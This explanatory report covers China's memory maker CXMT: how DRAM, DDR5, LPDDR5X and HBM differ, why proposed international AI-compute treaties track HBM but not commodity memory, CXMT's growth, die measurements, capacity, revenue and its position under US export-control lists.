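# CXMT's DDR5 and LPDDR5X memory and the monitoring of AI hardware

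## What kinds of memory do AI chips use, and why would a treaty track them?

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Most of the drafts rely on counting hardware. Inspectors would record AI chips and their main components at the few companies that make them, then follow each chip to a building they can watch. For memory, those companies are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. They do not include ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the fast working memory of computers, phones and AI chips. CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory, the DDR5 and LPDDR5X chips that go into servers, PCs and phones. If a state could build useful AI hardware around ordinary memory from its own factories, inspectors might never count that memory.

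### One kind of cell, three products

Each bit in a DRAM chip is stored in a cell made of one transistor and one very small capacitor. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one represents a 0. The transistor is a switch that lets the chip read or replace the charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep reading and restoring every cell, which is why this memory is called "dynamic". Because a two-part cell takes up very little silicon, DRAM is cheap enough to use in large quantities. A processor running an AI model keeps the model's parameters and the intermediate results of its calculations in DRAM and fetches them repeatedly.

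Memory factories make these cells on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Each wafer holds many dies, which are single rectangles of finished circuitry. One common DDR5 die has about 17 billion cells and stores 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. A wafer has room for roughly a thousand dies of that size, so it would hold about 2 terabytes if every die worked. Some dies always fail testing, and the share that pass, called the yield, matters as much to a company's output as the size of its factory.

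DDR5, LPDDR5X and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are all built from this cell. They differ in the circuits that move data on and off the die, and in how the maker packages the die. DDR5 is the current standard memory for PCs and servers, and usually comes as a row of chips on a plug-in module. LPDDR5X runs at lower voltages to save battery power, and phone and laptop makers solder it close to the processor. DDR5 and LPDDR5X are both commodity DRAM, which means they are standardised parts for a mass market. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies that sits right next to an AI processor.

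Memory makers move production capacity between HBM and standard memory such as DDR5 and LPDDR5. When customers were slow to approve SK Hynix's newest HBM, the company switched part of that capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, according to an analysis by the research firm TrendForce relayed in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Capacity has also moved the other way. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) cites an estimated 50% rise in DRAM costs in the last quarter of 2025 and attributes most of it to demand for HBM, which drew production away from standard chips.

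### What HBM adds

For decades, processor speeds have grown faster than memory speeds. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994. It is severe for AI chips, which often sit idle while they wait for data. Adding more wires between memory and processor would help, but a circuit board has limited room for them.

HBM gets around this in two steps. First, the memory maker stacks DRAM dies, typically eight or twelve, and joins them with through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical electrical connections through the dies. Another die at the bottom of the stack handles traffic with the processor. Then a packaging company places several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The leading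 version of this second step is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

The table compares the three types, using HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most HBM revenue.

| Type | Typical device | Data rate per pin | Bus width | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | Plug-in module in a PC or server | 4.8–8.8 Gb/s | 64 bits per module | PC and server makers, cloud companies |
| LPDDR5X | Chip soldered into a phone or thin laptop; also beside some AI chips | Up to about 8.5 Gb/s, with the fastest parts at 10.7 | Usually 64 bits in a phone | Phone and laptop makers |
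| HBM3E | Stack packaged beside an AI processor | 9.2–12.4 Gb/s | 1,024 bits per stack | Designers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |

HBM is only somewhat faster per pin. Nearly all of its advantage comes from its wider interface, which lets one stack of a typical HBM3E part reach 1.2 terabytes a second, with 24 or 36 gigabytes of capacity, according to Notebookcheck. Buyers pay heavily for this. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of combined spending on AI chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

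### Why so few companies make it

A company that can make good DRAM dies cannot necessarily make HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* lists the difficulties that arise after the dies are made: stacking, bonding, warping, and slow improvement in the share of finished packages that work. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-die stack comes out right 97% of the time, about 69% of stacks work, but at 90% per layer only 28% do. Real losses are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows how a modest gap in skill becomes a large gap in output.

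HBM's early history also explains some of the concentration. SK Hynix, which developed HBM with AMD, made the first chip in 2013, but demand was low for years. Wang writes in the December 2024 commentary *Export Controls and HBM* that Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small. Wang thinks Chinese memory makers probably passed over HBM for the same reason. When large language models created demand for HBM, the companies with experience had a long lead.

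SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers, and their combined share of revenue is similar. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint put revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Their order can change quickly, as Samsung had only 21% a quarter earlier, but no fourth company has sold enough to appear in the figures.

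CXMT is trying to become the fourth maker of HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late-October Reuters report that the company would begin limited HBM3E production within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable. SK Hynix's figure is around 70%. One of Reuters's sources said CXMT's part performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing. The Investor cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders.

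As of 25 November no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, although Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, was shipping HBM without naming a source for it. That looks well short of what AI Frontiers expected in February. Its best guess then was Chinese output of about 7 million units in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators of roughly the standard of Nvidia's H100. (The article has "dies", but its own sum, with eight stacks to an accelerator, only works for whole stacks.)

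China also built up a stock of imported HBM. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, enough for around 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Some of those stacks have presumably gone into chips by now. Inspectors who started counting shipments from Samsung's factories today would miss this entire stock.

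### How inspectors could verify an agreement through hardware

Governments that signed an AI agreement would not trust one another to keep it, so each would want something it could check. Algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

This is the reasoning behind a verified supply chain, a set of factories and suppliers whose output the agreement's monitors can count and trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which monitors would start tracking every new AI chip at fabrication and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a controlled facility. By default, chips could not be transferred out of the system, and a factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not track its output. *Mechanisms to Verify International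 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists tools for this, including custody records for each component, inspectors and cameras inside chip factories, interviews with employees, inventory audits, and a shared list of countries under export control. It adds that shared export controls appear difficult to maintain if a country later decides to break the deal.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if supply-chain tracking accounts for every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden computing sites only once, when the agreement begins. They rate that search as the task most likely to fail as the sites get smaller, and they rate supply-chain tracking as sufficient today. But their confidence in tracking depends on a concentrated supply chain: three makers of HBM, TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging and logic chips, and ASML, the single Dutch company that builds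 the most advanced lithography machines. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It also does not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is a large omission when a country has its own memory industry.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission. By the paper's estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3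 took 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a connected group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to fit the training limits. Working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A state that wanted to exceed the training ceiling in secret would therefore need a much bigger undeclared group of chips, called a covert cluster. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 operations in about a week.

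Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10^24 in the institute's draft to 10^27 in the two most permissive. Under a higher limit, a violator would need a larger cluster, and therefore more memory, to gain anything by breaking the rule.

No such agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for one does not yet exist, and they offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

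### Why HBM and not DDR5

The only memory these proposals single out is HBM. Under the institute's draft, monitors would start with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips. The draft also lists a large HBM capacity among the features that could help an inspector recognise a current AI chip. Epoch AI's finding that the industry makes HBM almost exclusively for AI supports the choice. Counting HBM stacks would give inspectors a rough advance count of AI chips, with little inconvenience to everyone else.

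HBM also moves through the supply chain as a separate part. SK Hynix or Samsung finishes a stack in one place and a packaging company joins it to a processor in another, so there is a handover to record. US officials relied on this separation when they restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Counting HBM can still go wrong, however. AI Frontiers describes Taiwanese companies that reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that the product appeared to comply with the rules but buyers in China could remove the memory. The treaty draft would address a similar problem by forbidding owners to salvage parts from discarded AI chips without permission.

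None of this applies to commodity DRAM, which has many uses besides AI. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projects that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. But data centres also run websites, payrolls and databases, and the remaining 30% still goes into an enormous number of phones, PCs and other devices. Monitors who wanted to account for every DDR5 and LPDDR5X chip would have to follow most of the electronics trade.

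Advanced logic chips raise a similar problem, since the same production lines serve phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. But a finished AI processor looks different from a phone processor, and a trained inspector could tell them apart. An inspector couldn't do the same with DDR5 dies, because AI clusters and office PCs use the same part, and the manufacturer may not know where a given die will end up.

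The draft treaty does have a rule that could cover commodity memory. Its 16-chip limit applies to memory as well as speed, so a group of AI chips also counts as too large if its accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The definition does not require that memory to be HBM. An inspector could apply the rule to a cluster that had already been found, but it would be little help in finding one, because a single large database server can hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of DDR5 without containing any AI chips.

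## How did CXMT grow, and what does it produce now?

In 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron controlled almost the whole DRAM business, protected by four decades of patents. That year the city government of Hefei, in eastern China, started a DRAM project with Zhu Yiming, who had already built a successful chip-design company, GigaDevice. The project became CXMT. Ten years later, CXMT has nearly as much factory capacity as Micron, though it gets much less memory out of each wafer.

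### A bankrupt company's design and a city's money

GigaDevice owned no factories and sold a different and much smaller kind of memory, so it could not give Zhu a DRAM cell design, a process for making it, or protection against patent suits. According to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a study from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, CXMT found all three in the remains of Qimonda, Europe's leading DRAM maker until its bankruptcy in January 2009. In 2015 a patent-licensing company called Polaris Innovations paid about €30 million for some 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications, and in December 2019 it licensed many of them to CXMT. CXMT's leaders once publicly claimed to have also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

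The most valuable part of this inheritance was the buried wordline. A wordline is the wire that switches on the transistors in a row of memory cells. Qimonda sank it into a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface, which cut the area of a cell by a quarter (from eight to six times the square of the smallest feature the factory can make). The trench also lengthened the path through the transistor, so less charge leaked. All three major suppliers now combine a buried wordline with a capacitor stacked above the transistor. CXMT therefore started from a design it could keep shrinking.

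Patents and documents leave out much of what engineers know about getting a process to work. CXMT hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and had led their work on stacked capacitors. Ping Er-xuan, who publicly presents CXMT's technical plans, previously worked at Micron, SanDisk and the equipment maker Applied Materials. The company also recruited heavily in Taiwan and in South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked there. The charges do not establish how much of CXMT's process came from Samsung, but Wang and colleagues argue that people have mattered more than the Qimonda papers in helping CXMT reach its current generation.

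The city of Hefei paid for most of this, putting up 14.4 billion of the first phase's 18 billion yuan and continuing to invest through nearly a decade of losses. Even after its first annual profit, in 2025, CXMT had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan. Later investors diluted the city's stake, but Hefei never sold its shares. By the time CXMT went public, its largest shareholder was a Hefei company with 21.67%, and state investment vehicles together held more than 30%.

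According to its prospectus, CXMT has no controlling shareholder. It is entitled to less than a third of the profits of two of the subsidiaries that run its factories, but voting agreements give it about three quarters of the votes in each. Wang and colleagues think the arrangement looks designed to manage how export-control officials and foreign investors see the company, and they describe CXMT as a strategic asset that the Chinese state can use for its policy aims.

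The city also built up a cluster of suppliers around the factory. Two companies that package and test chips are separated from it by only a street or a wall, and one of them, Xinfeng, earns over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. A wafer can become finished memory without leaving the neighbourhood, so inspectors have less movement to track than with HBM, which takes a longer route.

### From DDR5 to LPDDR6

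CXMT's DDR5 was in shops before its official launch in November 2025. By August, TechInsights, which takes chips apart and measures them, had found CXMT dies in a 32-gigabyte memory kit from the Chinese brand Gloway. Caixin Global (2025) reported speeds of up to 8,000 megabits per second per pin and dies holding up to 24 gigabits. The South China Morning Post put those dies about one generation behind the 32-gigabit DDR5 of the three major suppliers.

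CXMT is less far behind on speed. In August 2026 the module maker Colorful overclocked a pair of CXMT-based modules to more than 9,000 megabits per second, according to TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026). Overclocked speeds give little idea of how fast a data centre would run the modules.

CXMT's low-power memory has developed at a similar pace. TrendForce's *CXMT Confirms LPDDR5X Mass Production Began in May* (2025) reports CXMT's statement that it had been mass-producing LPDDR5X at 8,533 and 9,600 megabits per second since May 2025, with a 10,667-megabit version in customer trials by October. The trial version's speed matches that of the fastest LPDDR5X from the major suppliers. The dies held 12 or 16 gigabits.

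In September 2026 CXMT announced that its fifth-generation process, G5, had entered mass production. The first two G5 products are LPDDR5X parts for phones and portable electronics, built from 24-gigabit dies. Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, report the company's claim that G5 produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than the fourth generation, G4. DIGITIMES reporter Levi Li had written earlier that CXMT planned to start producing its next generation in late 2026, so the timing was close to plan.

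CXMT had announced LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, earlier the same month. The new memory first appeared in a Xiaomi folding phone. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) gives a peak speed of 12,800 megabits per second, and 10,667 when the memory works with the phone's processor. SK Hynix had finished developing its own LPDDR6 in March and planned to ship it in the second half of the year, while Samsung had announced no production date. An official quoted by The Investor said that if CXMT makes LPDDR6 mainly for limited demand, its real capacity and yields could be lower than "mass production" suggests.

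Older products still matter to CXMT. According to TrendForce's *CXMT*, the company became the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an earlier standard common in cheaper phones, after the Korean and American makers cut production. CXMT makes at least some of its LPDDR4X on G4, a recent process. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) covers one such die.

### Measuring the dies

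Speeds and launch dates come mostly from CXMT, but outsiders with the right microscope can measure its dies. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives TechInsights' measurements of three CXMT generations and of dies made on the process the major suppliers call 1b. The slides use two slightly different definitions of a gigabit, so the last column here is capacity divided by area.

| Maker and process | Die | Area (mm²) | Gigabits per mm² |
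|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G1 | 8 Gb DDR4 | 79.20 | 0.101 |
| CXMT G3 | 8 Gb LPDDR4X | 44.66 | 0.179 |
| CXMT G4 | 16 Gb DDR5 | 66.99 | 0.239 |
| SK Hynix 1b | 16 Gb DDR5 | 37.98 | 0.421 |
| Micron 1b | 16 Gb LPDDR5 | 36.78 | 0.435 |
| Samsung 1b | 16 Gb LPDDR5X | 36.68 | 0.436 |

CXMT more than doubled its density between G1 and G4, but its DDR5 die is still 76% larger than an SK Hynix die that holds the same amount of data. A wafer fits about 970 of CXMT's dies or 1,750 of SK Hynix's, by the usual approximation that allows for partial dies lost around the edge. If every die worked, the CXMT wafer would hold 1.9 terabytes and the SK Hynix wafer 3.5.

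Memory makers name their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. According to a TechInsights text on the industry forum SemiWiki, the dimensions of G4 correspond to 1z, and CXMT skipped a generation to reach G4. According to the same text, CXMT is three years behind the major suppliers, because they began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021.

G5 should narrow the difference. CXMT gives its "active area half-pitch" as 11.95 nanometres. The active areas are the small islands of silicon that hold the transistors, and the half-pitch is half the distance from one to the next. The half-pitch for G4, based on TechInsights' measurements, is 14.9 nanometres, so the spacing has shrunk by about 20%. The 16 nanometres that TechInsights gives for G4 is not comparable, because it works out to a third of the spacing between bitlines, the wires that carry data out of the cells.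 The 1b dies in the table have active-area half-pitches between 11.7 and 12.0 nanometres. If CXMT's figure is right, G5 has reached 1b on this dimension.

A cell has other dimensions, and Wang and colleagues class G5 as equivalent to 1a, one generation earlier. CXMT's claim of 50 per cent more dies per wafer fits their view, since it would raise the count from 970 to about 1,460, well short of SK Hynix's 1,750. Even that figure assumes the gain carries over to 16-gigabit DDR5, but CXMT measured it against an 8-gigabit baseline. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* that CXMT counted gross dies, meaning all dies on the wafer before testing. CXMT disclosed no yield, cost or production volume for G5, and a new process usually produces more faulty dies at first than the one it replaces.

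### Wafers per month

A memory maker's size is usually measured by wafer starts per month, the number of wafers its factories begin processing. A Citigroup analysis from late 2024, which TechPowerUp summarised, gave figures of 100,000 and 50,000 for CXMT's two Hefei factories. The company now runs three factories, two in Hefei and one in Beijing. TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) cites Reuters's figure of about 300,000 for all three combined.

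| Date | CXMT's wafer starts per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 150,000 (Hefei only) | TechPowerUp |
| End of 2025 | About 265,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| August 2026 | About 300,000 | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | About 350,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | About 420,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | About 500,000 | Wang and colleagues |

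Wang and colleagues expect that at the end of 2026 Samsung will have about 720,000, SK Hynix 595,000 and Micron 385,000. CXMT would then have a sixth of the four companies' combined capacity and be within 10% of Micron. All of these figures are outside estimates, so small differences between them mean little.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025. They give two estimates of its share of wafer capacity that year, 13% and 11%. On those numbers, a CXMT wafer produced between two thirds and four fifths as many bits as the average wafer elsewhere.

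Die sizes alone would suggest something nearer 55%. The difference is smaller partly because the major suppliers also run older processes and put many of their wafers into HBM, which uses far more silicon for the same amount of memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of commodity DRAM delivers more than three times the bits of a wafer of HBM.

CXMT's yield is harder to establish. Citigroup thought its DDR5 yield had risen from about 50% at the start of production to around 80% by late 2024. TrendForce reported a figure of 90% in August 2026, but it was repeating another outlet, which had taken the figure from a Chinese hardware site. Wang and colleagues suspect that yield on G4 is still below the 85–90% normal for a mature process of this kind, because CXMT's profit margins in 2024 and 2025 were lower than such yields should have produced. This evidence is indirect and predates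 the improvements CXMT has reported this year.

At yields of 80% to 90%, a wafer of G4 dies gives roughly 1.6 to 1.75 terabytes of working memory. At 300,000 wafers a month, three months of production would come to between 1.4 and 1.6 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Sales provide a rough check. CXMT's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan, or $17.8 billion, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). The average price of DRAM that quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). If CXMT charged 5% to 10% less than that, it sold between 1.2 and 1.3 exabytes. The wafer estimate should be higher, because it treats every wafer as G4 commodity memory when some carry older, less dense designs or HBM. So CXMT is probably producing about 5 exabytes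 of memory a year.

Large dies also make memory more expensive to produce, because a wafer costs much the same to process however many bits it holds. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's cost per bit of DDR5 is more than 30% above that of each of the three major suppliers. This hardly matters commercially at present, though it would be a serious handicap in an ordinary market. It would matter less to a government that wanted a domestic supply for its own purposes.

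Wafer counts can also understate growth in memory output. If CXMT converted all its lines from G4 to G5 and the claimed improvement held up, 350,000 wafers a month would carry as much memory as 525,000 do now. Monitors who tracked capacity only by counting wafers or watching for new buildings would miss that increase.

### What it sells, and to whom

Nearly everything CXMT makes is commodity DRAM. Its main products, the DDR and LPDDR families, brought in 60.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to the auditors' report on its accounts, *审计报告*. That is 97% of the 61.8 billion yuan in total revenue reported in Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). Wang and colleagues put the share at roughly 99%. Low-power memory brought in 66% of revenue and DDR 32%, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*.

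At the end of 2025, HBM took only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers. Wang and colleagues expect nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, partly because they assume the government will press CXMT to make more HBM. The company itself currently benefits more from making commodity memory, which earns higher margins and yields more bits per wafer.

CXMT is shifting its output towards server memory. It has reduced the share of mobile memory because smartphone demand is weak, and TrendForce expects server memory to eventually become its largest segment. Someone in the AI server business in Shenzhen told Yicai that their company used to buy from Micron and has bought much more from CXMT this year. Alibaba's cloud division is a major customer and owns nearly 4% of CXMT's shares.

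Sales outside mainland China and Hong Kong made up only 3% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, so foreign buyers and customs officials see little of what the company produces. HP, Asus and Acer have started putting its chips in some notebooks, but only in small volumes, because CXMT is reserving much of its output for Chinese customers such as Huawei.

CXMT also has little spare capacity. Its output is reportedly booked through 2027, with its factories running at 95% utilisation. TrendForce cites an estimate that Apple needs 600 million gigabytes (0.6 exabytes) of memory for its devices in China. CXMT could meet only part of that need, even though the full amount is at most about half of what CXMT sells in a quarter.

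### A boom in prices

CXMT had 7.67% of world DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026). TrendForce puts its share at 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and 9.5% in the second. Counterpoint's figures, reported by 박, put it at 10% in the second quarter and 9% in the third, up from 5% a year earlier. In the third quarter, Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could slip further as the Korean companies sell more of the newest HBM.

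CXMT's losses attributable to shareholders were 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, followed by a profit of 1.9 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the company earned 77.6 billion yuan, with a gross margin of 85%, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit*. *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026) reports that the company expected to earn between 131 and 132.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year.

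Most of this growth came from higher prices. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average price per bit rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall. The number of bits it shipped grew by 11% in the last of those quarters. Across the industry, third-quarter shipments rose by only about 4% in bits, while revenue reached about $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier.

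CXMT has been able to charge close to what its competitors charge. In the first quarter, its price per bit was only 5% to 10% below that of the major suppliers, partly because those suppliers sell more of the expensive memory used in servers. A trader in Shenzhen's electronics market told Yicai that some CXMT products cost as much as Samsung's or more, and attributed this to the shortage rather than to quality.

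CXMT's large profits could shrink quickly. TrendForce explains that profits rise and fall more sharply than prices because a memory factory costs almost as much to run when prices are low. But CXMT now has its own money to build with, after a decade of depending on Hefei's.

CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, in what Financial News (2026) described as a "blockbuster debut". The company had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, with 20.5 billion for production lines and upgrades to its DRAM technology and 9 billion for research. The final terms in the China Securities Journal (2026) were 6.69 billion new shares at 8.66 yuan each, which comes to 57.9 billion yuan.

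### New factories

CXMT is building in Shanghai and Hefei, and has discussed a second factory in Beijing with the local authorities. Those talks were at an early stage in August. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that these projects could raise CXMT's capacity above 600,000 wafers a month, double the present level. A leading DRAM factory typically costs more than $10 billion.

The Shanghai site is the largest of the three. It should be two to three times the size of CXMT's main Hefei site, with equipment installed from late 2026 and volume production in 2027, according to Nikkei reporting in Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Wang and colleagues think the finished Shanghai site alone could process more than 400,000 wafers a month.

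They do not expect it to fill quickly, though. They forecast that CXMT will add about 70,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 80,000 in 2028, with little scope for faster growth because factories take so long to build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will also be expanding, so CXMT's share of world capacity would be around 17% in both years. Its share of bits would reach 12% in 2027. These forecasts assume that CXMT can keep buying or making the equipment it needs.

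### China's other DRAM makers

Three more Chinese companies plan to mass-produce DRAM. Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) has a site in Jinjiang, in the south-east, and Swaysure is based in Shenzhen. The third, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), is China's main producer of flash, the memory that stores files when a device is off, and is moving into DRAM with its subsidiary XMC. According to Nikkei's sources, about half of YMTC's new factory in Wuhan is meant for DRAM. One of them said the company had been developing its own DRAM for more than two years.

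Citrini Research, an investment research firm, has tried to forecast all of them. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* presents the model's figures in thousands of wafer starts per month.

| Company | End of 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 350 | 950 |
| YMTC and XMC | 50 | 200 |
| Swaysure | None yet | 140 |
| JHICC | None yet | 120 |

The 2030 column adds up to 1.41 million wafers a month, about twice what Samsung has now. Citrini expects China to need most of that output itself. In the model, CXMT's technology also improves steadily, and more than half of its 2030 wafers are on the 1b and 1c generations.

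Some of this capacity is little more than empty buildings so far. Citrini also gives a nearer-term total of 600,000 for the whole country, but that includes 140,000 for a Swaysure factory whose construction is complete and 60,000 for a first phase at JHICC that still needs equipment. Citrini includes neither in its estimate of actual production for 2026. The smaller companies also need a competitive manufacturing process. Citrini says the government is pushing CXMT to share its technology with them, but even if CXMT were willing, it would need time to transfer a process that took it years to get right.

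Citrini's forecast for CXMT is also much steeper than Wang and colleagues'. Growing from 350,000 to 950,000 in four years means adding 150,000 a year, about twice the pace Wang and colleagues expect in 2027 and 2028. If they are right about those two years, CXMT would have to add another 450,000 in 2029 and 2030 to reach 950,000.

Equipment is the biggest uncertainty. Citrini admits that China is harder to forecast than the established producers, and that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, could delay expansion by a couple of years by cutting off access to lithography machines. Citrini expects Chinese-made machines to meet the need, so that lithography no longer limits production after 2028. Tom's Hardware doubts this because Chinese suppliers had not yet delivered a commercial machine of the required type. It does not expect their tools to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s.

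## Which US export-control lists is CXMT on, and what do they restrict?

CXMT does not appear to be on any US export-control list. The one that would hurt it most is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. A committee of several US departments approved CXMT for that list in 2025, but Commerce had still not published the entry in early December 2026. CXMT is, however, on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", called the Section 1260H list after the clause of the defence act that created it. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there in June 2026. This list affects what the Defense Department may buy, but it does not restrict exports.

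| Measure | CXMT's position | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | On it since January 2025 | Defense Department contracts with CXMT, from 30 June 2026 |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act | Named in the law | Federal purchases of electronics containing CXMT chips, from 23 December 2027 |
| Entity List | Committee approval in 2025, but no published entry | Exports of US-controlled goods, software and technology to CXMT |
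| Foreign direct product rule for listed companies | Would need an Entity List entry that invokes it | Exports to CXMT of some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology |
| Affiliates Rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Exports to companies at least half owned by a listed company |

### Who may buy from CXMT

Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. At first a listing mainly damaged a company's reputation, but Congress later added purchasing restrictions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or a firm under its control. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover listed companies' products bought through other suppliers. But the law exempts components, so it would not by itself stop the Pentagon from buying laptops that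 contain CXMT memory chips.

Section 5949 closes that gap for the whole federal government. From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, or SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer of logic chips. They can keep equipment already in use. *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory* (Zuhair) describes a proposed rule against the three companies' chips in government products, which appears to be the regulation that would implement Section 5949. The ban could also affect computers sold to the public, because a manufacturer that sells the same model to agencies and consumers may prefer to leave CXMT's chips out of every unit instead of managing two versions.

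Neither law costs CXMT much at the moment, because it sells nearly everything in China and customers there would take whatever Americans didn't buy.

### What an Entity List entry would add

Commerce's most recent additions to the Entity List carry the usual terms. In a rule filed on 23 November 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced AI chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these firms anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The EAR cover almost all American goods, software and technology, including ordinary items that most Chinese factories can buy without a licence.

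Country-wide controls already cover the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so the main change for CXMT would be to everything else it gets from American suppliers. Spare parts, software updates and technical help for older machines would all need licences, which Commerce would probably refuse.

An entry would not stop anyone from buying CXMT's memory. Apple, for example, could still put CXMT chips in its phones, but it might need a licence to send CXMT the technical information for adapting a chip to a particular iPhone model.

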